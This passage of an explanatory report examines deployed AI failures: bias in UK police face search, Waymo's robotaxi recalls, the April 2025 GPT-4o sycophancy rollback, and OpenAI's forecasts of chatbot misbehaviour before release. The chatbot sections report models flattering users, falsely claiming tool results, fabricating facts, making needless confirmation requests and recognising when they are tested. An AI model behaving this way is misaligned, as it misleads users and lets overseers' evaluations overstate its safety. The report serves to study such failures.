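Cognitec's training data are not public, so it is unknown whether a lack of examples from some groups caused the differences. If the data contained few Black women, the model would have learned less about how their faces differ, and it would have given high similarity scores to photos of different Black women. That would fit the table, but other explanations might too.

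Poor exposure of darker skin is unlikely to be the whole cause. A camera may underexpose darker skin and lose detail, which could make faces look more alike to the software. But the laboratory took the same kinds of photographs of everyone, with faces in focus, and Black men had fewer false positives at 0.80 than Asian people of either sex.

An unbalanced database cannot explain the differences by ethnicity and sex, because the test database had about 30,000 photographs from each group. Imbalance may explain some of the difference by age. Three-quarters of the photographs showed people aged 40 or under, while the rest showed people whose ages spanned more than three decades. The database therefore had fewer people of a similar age who might look like an older volunteer.

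The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) provides better evidence because it tested the replacement algorithm with the same volunteers' photographs and almost the same database. At a threshold where Idemia's overall false-positive rate was 2.0%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women, 1.1% for white women and 1.9% for white men. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's overall rate was 2.7%, and its rates for those groups, in the same order, were 9.9%, 0.1% and 0.0%. The photographs and database alone therefore cannot have produced a gap as wide as Cognitec's. Something in its model must have contributed, whether the training data, the design or the way it calculates scores.

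The police were also using an old version of Cognitec's software. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The current version is 5.9. If Cognitec is right, some of the problem came from not upgrading, but the company did not say which change helped.

### The replacement and the events of 2026

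The Home Office planned to start operational testing of Idemia's software in early 2026. In the laboratory's test, the software's highest score for photographs of two different people was 3,051 on its own scale, and its lowest for two photographs of the same person was 3,981, so it made no mistakes at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. This is much better than Cognitec's result, but the laboratory found that range using scores from the same test, so a threshold in the middle of it still needs checking on new photographs.

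If every search were independent, finding no false positives in 3,914 searches would put the true rate below about 0.08%, by the rule of three. But the pictures came from only 401 people, and pictures of the same person may give similar results. If all of a person's pictures gave the same result, the test would amount to 401 trials, and the limit would rise to about 0.7%, or 5% for the 60 Black women. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, which gives strangers more chances to score highly, and poor CCTV pictures can lower the scores of genuine matches. Either change could close the gap between strangers' scores and those of genuine matches.

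Oversight increased during the year. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes audits that included Leicestershire's use of face search, and reports that Essex Police had paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that in August the regulator called on forces to follow its recommendations.

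In November, the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Later that month, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr covered a warning from HMICFRS in *Αναγνώριση προσώπου στη Βρετανία* (2026). According to the article, the people who must decide whether a possible match justifies knocking on someone's door do not always seem to have clear instructions.

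## Waymo's robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It develops the driving system and owns the cars, so it is both developer and deployer. It monitors the fleet and can send new software to every car, whereas British police forces were still searching faces with an outdated version of Cognitec's software. Few developers are better placed to notice and repair a failure, but Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after updates meant to prevent both.

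A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it has approval to drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on SAE International's scale of automation. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving, with no human ready to take over, but only in specific areas or conditions, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

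When a developer's cars handle a situation badly, it can improve the software to lower the failure rate in that situation. It can also narrow the domain to reduce the situation's share of all driving, ideally to zero, though this leaves the software's weakness in place.

### Recalls without a garage

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and provide a remedy. The report gives the number of vehicles, the defect, the events that led the company to identify it, and the remedy. Owners of ordinary cars then get a letter and take the car to a dealer. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it has no outside owners to notify, and its repairs are mostly software updates. In the school-bus case, every car had received the update more than three weeks before Waymo filed the recall.

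A company can also file a recall before it has a repair. After Waymo's flood recall, NHTSA noted the company's temporary measure and told it to submit an amended report once it could describe the final remedy. If NHTSA suspects that a remedy has not worked, it can open a recall query. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) explains that a query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but is not itself a finding that the remedy failed.

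In its filings for the school-bus, flood and June freeway recalls, Waymo estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. Waymo's cars share software, so they also share its mistakes, whereas a bad batch of brakes may affect only some of the cars in a recall.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars could recognise a school bus and stop for it. Waymo had also designed them to get out of the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses, because a stationary car can block a bus that needs to move.

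In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After a car stopped for a school bus, the system sometimes calculated from the new predictions that the car was blocking the bus. The rule about priority vehicles then made the car move off while the bus's stop arm was still out.

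The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. Testing either alone could have missed the problem. The distribution shift was inside the software, because the predictions that the old rule relied on had changed while school buses had stayed the same. Road testing during the summer holidays would also have involved few school buses, although Waymo has not given this as a reason.

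Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car leaving a side street stopped at a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. It is unclear from the filings whether these were the same event. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

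That month, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the conflict between the rule and the new predictions. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. It validated the fix and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, the cars no longer put getting out of the way ahead of waiting for a school bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of no collisions and 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November.

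The fix may not have ended the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these cars may not have had the update, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo's recall relied on the software update and did not include this limit.

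Austin counted 19 incidents. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. At least some of the district's buses carry cameras that photograph any vehicle passing an extended stop arm. These cameras record a violation even if the car's software never detected a school bus. They provide a check independent of the software, as did the specialists in India who regraded photographs that the eye-screening system had classified as healthy. A developer that relied only on its own software to find these events might miss the cases in which the software was most wrong.

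### The remote worker's answer

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an Austin school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and extended its stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

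The NTSB's account suggests that the car handled the first part of this encounter correctly. It recognised a possible school bus, stopped, and waited for the answer. So this was probably a different failure from the one Waymo repaired in November, although the NTSB is still investigating the cause.

It was partly human error, but Waymo's designers also chose how much weight the car would give to remote assistance, which SAE International defines as information or advice. One piece of wrong advice was enough to make the car pass a bus it had stopped for. A more cautious design could have required a second opinion, or kept the car in place while its cameras showed an extended stop arm. That would sometimes leave cars stuck behind a parked bus with broken lights, which is presumably the kind of problem remote assistance exists to solve.

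Remote workers, like the operators who check face matches for the British police, affect how often the whole system fails. If a fleet sent them this question 200 times a day and they answered wrongly once in a thousand times, it would pass a stopped bus about once every five school days. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer needs to test the workers along with the software.

Six vehicles passed the bus while it was loading that morning, and five of them had human drivers. One of those drivers was following the Waymo car and passed the bus after it.

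### Most of the incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

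The published counts cannot be added together because they measure different things. Austin's schools recorded 19 incidents, and Atlanta's public schools recorded another six. Waymo linked 12 citations to one defect. NHTSA's table lists eight citations from the Austin district and, as Bot Mutiny points out, marks the total as confidential.

Without the total number of incidents, it is hard to tell how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the query came almost a year after the repair. NHTSA's "majority" of incidents after the fix is therefore consistent with a fix that helped or one that did nothing. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the ten months after it. Then 60% came after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 1.5. If the fix had done nothing and the cars met school buses at a steady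 rate, we would expect 50 incidents in those ten months, or 83% of the total.

NHTSA's investigation also covered more kinds of incident than Waymo's recall. The recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then moved off too soon. NHTSA asked about any car that passed a bus while the stop arm was out, or while children were about to board, boarding or finishing, including cars that never slowed down and cars that drove on because of a remote worker. The November update could therefore have fully repaired the fault that Waymo found and still left many incidents of the kind that NHTSA counts. NHTSA has good reason to use the broader definition, because the difference is irrelevant to the safety of a child crossing the road.

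Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it.

Waymo has also tried to test its cars with a wider variety of school buses. A trade article included in testimony to the Oregon Legislature describes tests in a parking lot with two Waymo cars and seven school buses of different makes. Such tests can check whether the cars recognise each make of bus, but they are less likely to reproduce a busy road where other drivers ignore the stop arm and a worker in another state has to judge the scene from a screen.

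### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed, but kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on faster roads. A car that enters deep water can lose control.

On the same day, without waiting for a software repair, Waymo changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 driverless vehicles. As of its 6 May filing, it was still working on a final remedy.

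Waymo acted after a single event, which makes sense here because that event made the defect obvious. Narrowing the domain was also much faster than repairing the software. It took less than a day for floods, while about six weeks passed between the first known school-bus event and the start of the software update. Narrowing the domain also needs no new training data, and cars that stay off a road cannot drive into water on it.

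The protection depends on predicting where the water will be. If a drain blocks on a dry day, or a storm is heavier than forecast, a car may meet a flood where the restrictions allow it to drive, and its software may again slow down and drive in. Every restriction also means lost trips. Waymo loses relatively few by avoiding fast, flood-prone roads in heavy rain. Keeping away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin requested, would close parts of a city to its cars every weekday, which may help explain why Waymo chose restrictions for floods and software for the problem around schools.

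### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, after years of testing on California highways. The first recorded construction incidents happened in Phoenix the next spring, when one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo limited its freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

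On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes with construction under way. Waymo said the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. Better information about planned closures had evidently not been enough to prevent this. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

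Waymo described its remedy only in general terms in the June version of its report to NHTSA, but gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and to let remote workers help more if a car entered one anyway. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

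Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again in the autumn. They did so eight times between 1 October and 6 November, the day Waymo sent out an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway police who were deliberately slowing the traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

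California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates driverless cars in the state, narrowed Waymo's operational design domain by barring its cars from freeways, effective 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrections. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a second freeway recall. Waymo has no final remedy yet, so its cars remain off freeways.

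Waymo filed another recall the same day. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. A Waymo car had been following the officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car probably acted as if the order to stop had ended once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

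### Reconciling the freeway counts

News reports give different totals for the freeway incidents, mostly because they cover different periods.

| Dates in 2026 | Place | Cars entering closed roads or lanes | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | 6 | Temporary limits, then better information about closures |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Limits from the next day, new software in June |
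| 1 October to 6 November | Not reported | 8 | Update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Near Burlingame, California | 3 | No freeway driving after California's ban |

ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents, the sum of the first two rows. The "nearly a dozen" in Wilkins' article refers to the 11 in the last two rows. Together, the recalls cover 24 entries. The three cars that California reported near Burlingame are almost certainly the three from 9 November in Waymo's filing, so they should not be counted again. The encounter with the police on Highway 280 came a day later and involved no closed construction lane, so it is not among the 24.

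Sources also differ on the number of vehicles in the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is the June figure, while Rivers gives 4,488. The June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recalls also covered the sixth generation. Some of the cars that entered closed lanes in the autumn may therefore have been sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not cover.

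Entries fell only slightly after the June repair, from 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May to 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo restricted its freeway driving for part of the spring and had a larger fleet by the autumn. If the cars drove four times as many freeway miles in the second period, the rate per mile fell by almost 80%. Outsiders cannot judge the repair's effect unless Waymo publishes its freeway miles or, better still, the number of closures its cars passed.

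The entries also cluster by date, with the 13 in spring happening on only three days. Waymo cars share the same software, so when one misreads a row of cones, the next may make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver may well read the cones correctly. Seven entries in one day could therefore be closer to one repeated failure than to seven separate ones. The repetition also makes a pattern stand out sooner, and Waymo can take the whole fleet off the freeway within a day.

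### How long a fix has to work before anyone can trust it

The eight entries in the 37 days up to 6 November average about 0.22 a day. At that rate, three days in a row without an entry would happen about half the time by chance, even if an update had no effect. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 14 days without an entry to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, and about 140 to be confident that it had fallen by nine-tenths. Clustering makes both periods longer, because the same number of entries comes from fewer separate occasions.

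Developers test a fix in other ways before release, because no company would want to put road workers at risk for 140 days to measure its progress. They can replay recordings of the original incidents, run simulations, and drive past real closures with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with such a specialist on board. These methods can confirm that the cars no longer make the mistakes that prompted the fix, but they are less reliable for showing how the cars will handle an arrangement of cones that the engineers haven't recorded.

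Held-out tests have the same weakness. Waymo's school-bus fix passed validation, but that did not rule out further incidents. A developer could improve such tests by having a separate team invent closures and school-bus scenes that the repair team never sees. It could also bring the cars back in stages, beginning with freeways where no construction is planned.

### What caused the failures

All these incidents involved uncommon situations, but Waymo does not say in its filings that the training data lacked them. In the flood, the system detected water that might be too deep, and in the January school-bus case, it stopped for a possible school bus and sent a query about it. The error in both cases was the later decision to drive on.

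The school-bus fault of autumn 2025 came from two parts of the software that worked badly together. More examples of school buses might not have prevented it, because the cars were already stopping for them. Waymo needed a test that followed a whole encounter, from the first sight of the bus until the stop arm went back in. The collision at the intersection may have a similar explanation, since the car seems to have recognized the officer's order and then stopped following it too early.

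Thin coverage is most plausible for the freeway cases, in which cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs and those in the Bay Area may not have recognised the construction zone. Construction companies can lay out cones in many ways, at night and around curves, and few drivers meet the same arrangement twice. But a car could fail to recognise a zone because the system had too few examples, because a sensor picked up the cones too late, or because a setting required too much certainty before the car treated a lane as closed. The Bay Area filing also gives a competing explanation, that the cars prioritised other hazards, which more pictures of cones would not fix.

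These failures need different fixes. If a situation is missing from the training data, the developer has to collect or simulate it. If two rules conflict, engineers have to decide which one takes priority. If a remote worker gives wrong answers, they need a better view of the scene, better instructions or a second person to check. Collecting more data after every incident would have fixed only some of these failures, and those by luck.

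### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo says its cars are much safer than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as reporting twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. By September 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Waymo made these comparisons itself, using human benchmarks that it considers statistically comparable.

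The crash statistics can be true despite all the failures above, because most of the incidents hit nobody and so were not counted as crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault or from the closed freeway lanes in the autumn. A car that passed every stopped school bus it met would still have a perfect crash record if it happened to hit nobody. The 12 citations came from roughly two months of driving, or about 18 million miles at the rate NHTSA gives, so these encounters were also a tiny part of the fleet's driving.

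Even a serious crash would barely change the average. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo has 5, which is 95% fewer. If a Waymo car then hits a road worker in a closed lane, Waymo has 6, which is 94% fewer. The company could still truthfully advertise a much better record than human drivers, even though road workers would have good reason to want its cars off the freeway.

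The crash record does include other dangers to children. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries to NHTSA, which opened a separate investigation. A collision like this counts against Waymo even if a human driver could not have avoided it, while driving past a loading school bus counts only if it ends in a crash.

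A fair comparison for school buses would divide illegal passes by stopped buses encountered, both for Waymo and for human drivers on the same roads. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before it decided on the December recall, and the company said it believed the updated cars did better than people. The five human drivers in Austin make that easy to believe, but nobody can check it unless Waymo publishes both rates. A school district may also reasonably expect more from an automated system than from human drivers, because the system doesn't get impatient or look at a phone.

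Banning Waymo's cars from freeways could lead to more injuries than it prevents if would-be passengers travel in human-driven cars instead and human drivers crash more often on freeways than Waymo does. Waymo had offered the public freeway rides for only a year, with interruptions, so its record, built mostly on city streets, may be a poor guide to how they compare there. Before the cars can return to California's freeways, the state requires Waymo to prove that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, rather than show a better average safety record.

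## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and later forecasts of chatbot behaviour

OpenAI both develops the chatbot ChatGPT and runs it for the public, so it can change the software for every user at once, as Waymo can for its cars. But OpenAI has less control than Waymo over the situations its product meets, because people can type whatever they like. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT then used. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 28 April, OpenAI was withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic.

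Sycophancy is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even if it is untrue or bad for them. OpenAI's main account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "too sycophantic and annoying".

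### A new reward for being liked

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. OpenAI then shapes the model's behaviour in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

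The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

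Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, then:

total score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user rating

The honest answer scores higher at w = 0.25, by 0.75 to about 0.68, but at w = 0.5 the flattering answer leads by 0.75 to 0.70. These numbers are invented, but they show how two changes that each take a quarter of the weight from the main signal could pass separate tests and still favour flattery when combined. Waymo's school-bus fault also came from two parts of the software that had worked acceptably until engineers combined them.

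### The checks that the update passed

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that test areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

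The company also ran an A/B test, in which a developer gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users, keeps the others on the old one, and compares the results. Because the choice is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the version and not from the people. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small group with the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports, citing four employees, that users of this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back daily.

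Before release, experienced staff also talk to each new model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the update felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the model's good scores, and it released the model because the A/B test users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. This stronger version is plausible, because the newspaper had spoken to employees, while OpenAI was explaining its own mistake within a week of making it. In both accounts, staff objected and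 OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's post in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the company's biggest mistake.

### Withdrawal within five days

Apart from the A/B test, OpenAI did not release the update in stages, so everyone had it by Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

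OpenAI could act this fast because it still had a working older model and did not have to find the cause first, as Waymo's engineers did before they could write a fix for school buses. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

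### Approval in the moment

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It could, for instance, have asked the model each factual question twice, with the user stating a wrong opinion in one version, and counted how often the answer changed to agree with the user. The testers could then have weighed that count against the A/B results. But, like any stress test, this one would have detected only the problem it was built for.

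OpenAI also had a poor measure of whether an answer was good for the user, because a thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading. A person who asks for encouragement to send an angry message to their boss may like the answer but regret following it a week later. Epic's billing labels were a similarly convenient but poor measure of sepsis.

The A/B test used real conversations with people from the population that would receive the update, so it did not have the distribution shift found in most of the earlier cases. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the new version. The ratings had also become part of the training reward, so they were no longer an independent check. The conversations in the test were new, but if people tend to reward flattery, that bias affected both the training and the test.

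OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if it meant asking people later whether the advice had been good. Counting how often they returned might not help, since HH reportedly did well on that measure too.

All this mattered more because people had changed how they used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that many users had begun to ask for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. Users' requests had drifted, and the release tests did not reflect the change.

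### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a model on ordinary conversations before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. Suppose the company is about to replace model Y with model X:

1. The researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with Y. They remove identifying details, keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
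2. Model X writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers write a fixed set of instructions for each known or newly found kind of misbehaviour. Another language model, the grader, uses them to label every response. The share that it flags is the forecast for X.
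5. After X's release, the same grader labels a sample of real responses, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated responses for harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The researchers measure error as the larger rate divided by the smaller one, so a true rate of 15 per 100,000 would give an error of 1.5. They chose a ratio because a doubling in the rate of a rare harm matters even when the absolute change is tiny.

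The method avoids testing models on the wrong mixture of cases. OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts" tests use real conversations in which earlier models behaved badly. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe response to 21% of the harassment prompts in these tests, but to only about 0.06% of messages in real use. The tests help find weaknesses, but they do not measure how often users will meet them.

### How accurate the forecasts were

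Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate to false claims of having finished a task. Their main results combine the forecasts for the last three models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

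The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The April forecasts are blinded, since the outcomes could not have influenced them, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4.

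The table gives seven of the 20 categories, chosen to include good and bad forecasts. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| False claims about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
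| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of false claims about tools almost exactly, even though that rate more than tripled. Its worst forecast was 21 times too low and concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for emotional reliance is also troubling after the events of 2025, because it was slightly below the previous model's rate, but the real rate rose to two and a half times that level.

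Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with two simpler ones. One converted Challenging Prompts scores into estimated real rates using earlier models' results. The simulation came closer in six of the nine categories that could be compared. This is weak statistical evidence (p = 0.047), because the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts made before release, the advantage could easily have been chance (p = 0.13).

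The other comparison assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. On average, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than this assumption. The result depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation would have beaten the assumption without its poor forecast for fabricated facts, and would have done much worse than the assumption without its excellent forecast for false claims about tools.

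The researchers emphasise that the simulation did better when a rate changed by at least half, and in those cases it beat the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so a developer cannot choose to trust only the forecasts for those rates.

It is easier to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Across the three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, while the older tests, Challenging Prompts, got 7 right. Three of the six changes the older tests missed concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on them, so they could not show any change. When small changes are included, the results are closer, with the simulation right on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts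 on 16.

### Users' requests and the test environment

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different requests, or because the simulation does not reproduce the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment with the same model. Since the model and the mix of requests were the same, any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the test environment or from chance.

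Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from the real product's, which they have since fixed. Distribution shift in users' requests was therefore a smaller problem here than in many earlier cases, but these models followed one another within months, and people used them in much the same way.

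Rates of misbehaviour varied from week to week even while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed between models. OpenAI also adjusted system prompts during that time, so not all of the variation came from users. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, although a longer period would better cover seasonal uses such as schoolwork.

### Models that recognise a test

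Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Such a model might behave better in a test than in use, which would make its score a poor guide to its behaviour after release, even when the test covers the right situations.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate run of the same model and asked it to identify which came from tests. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

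This experiment measures whether the model can recognise a test when someone asks it to. The researchers also looked for mentions of being tested in the reasoning the model writes before it answers. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases. The rate in real conversations was 0.018%, and the rate in simulated ones was within a factor of 2.6 of that. This method would miss any cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

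### A version for outsiders

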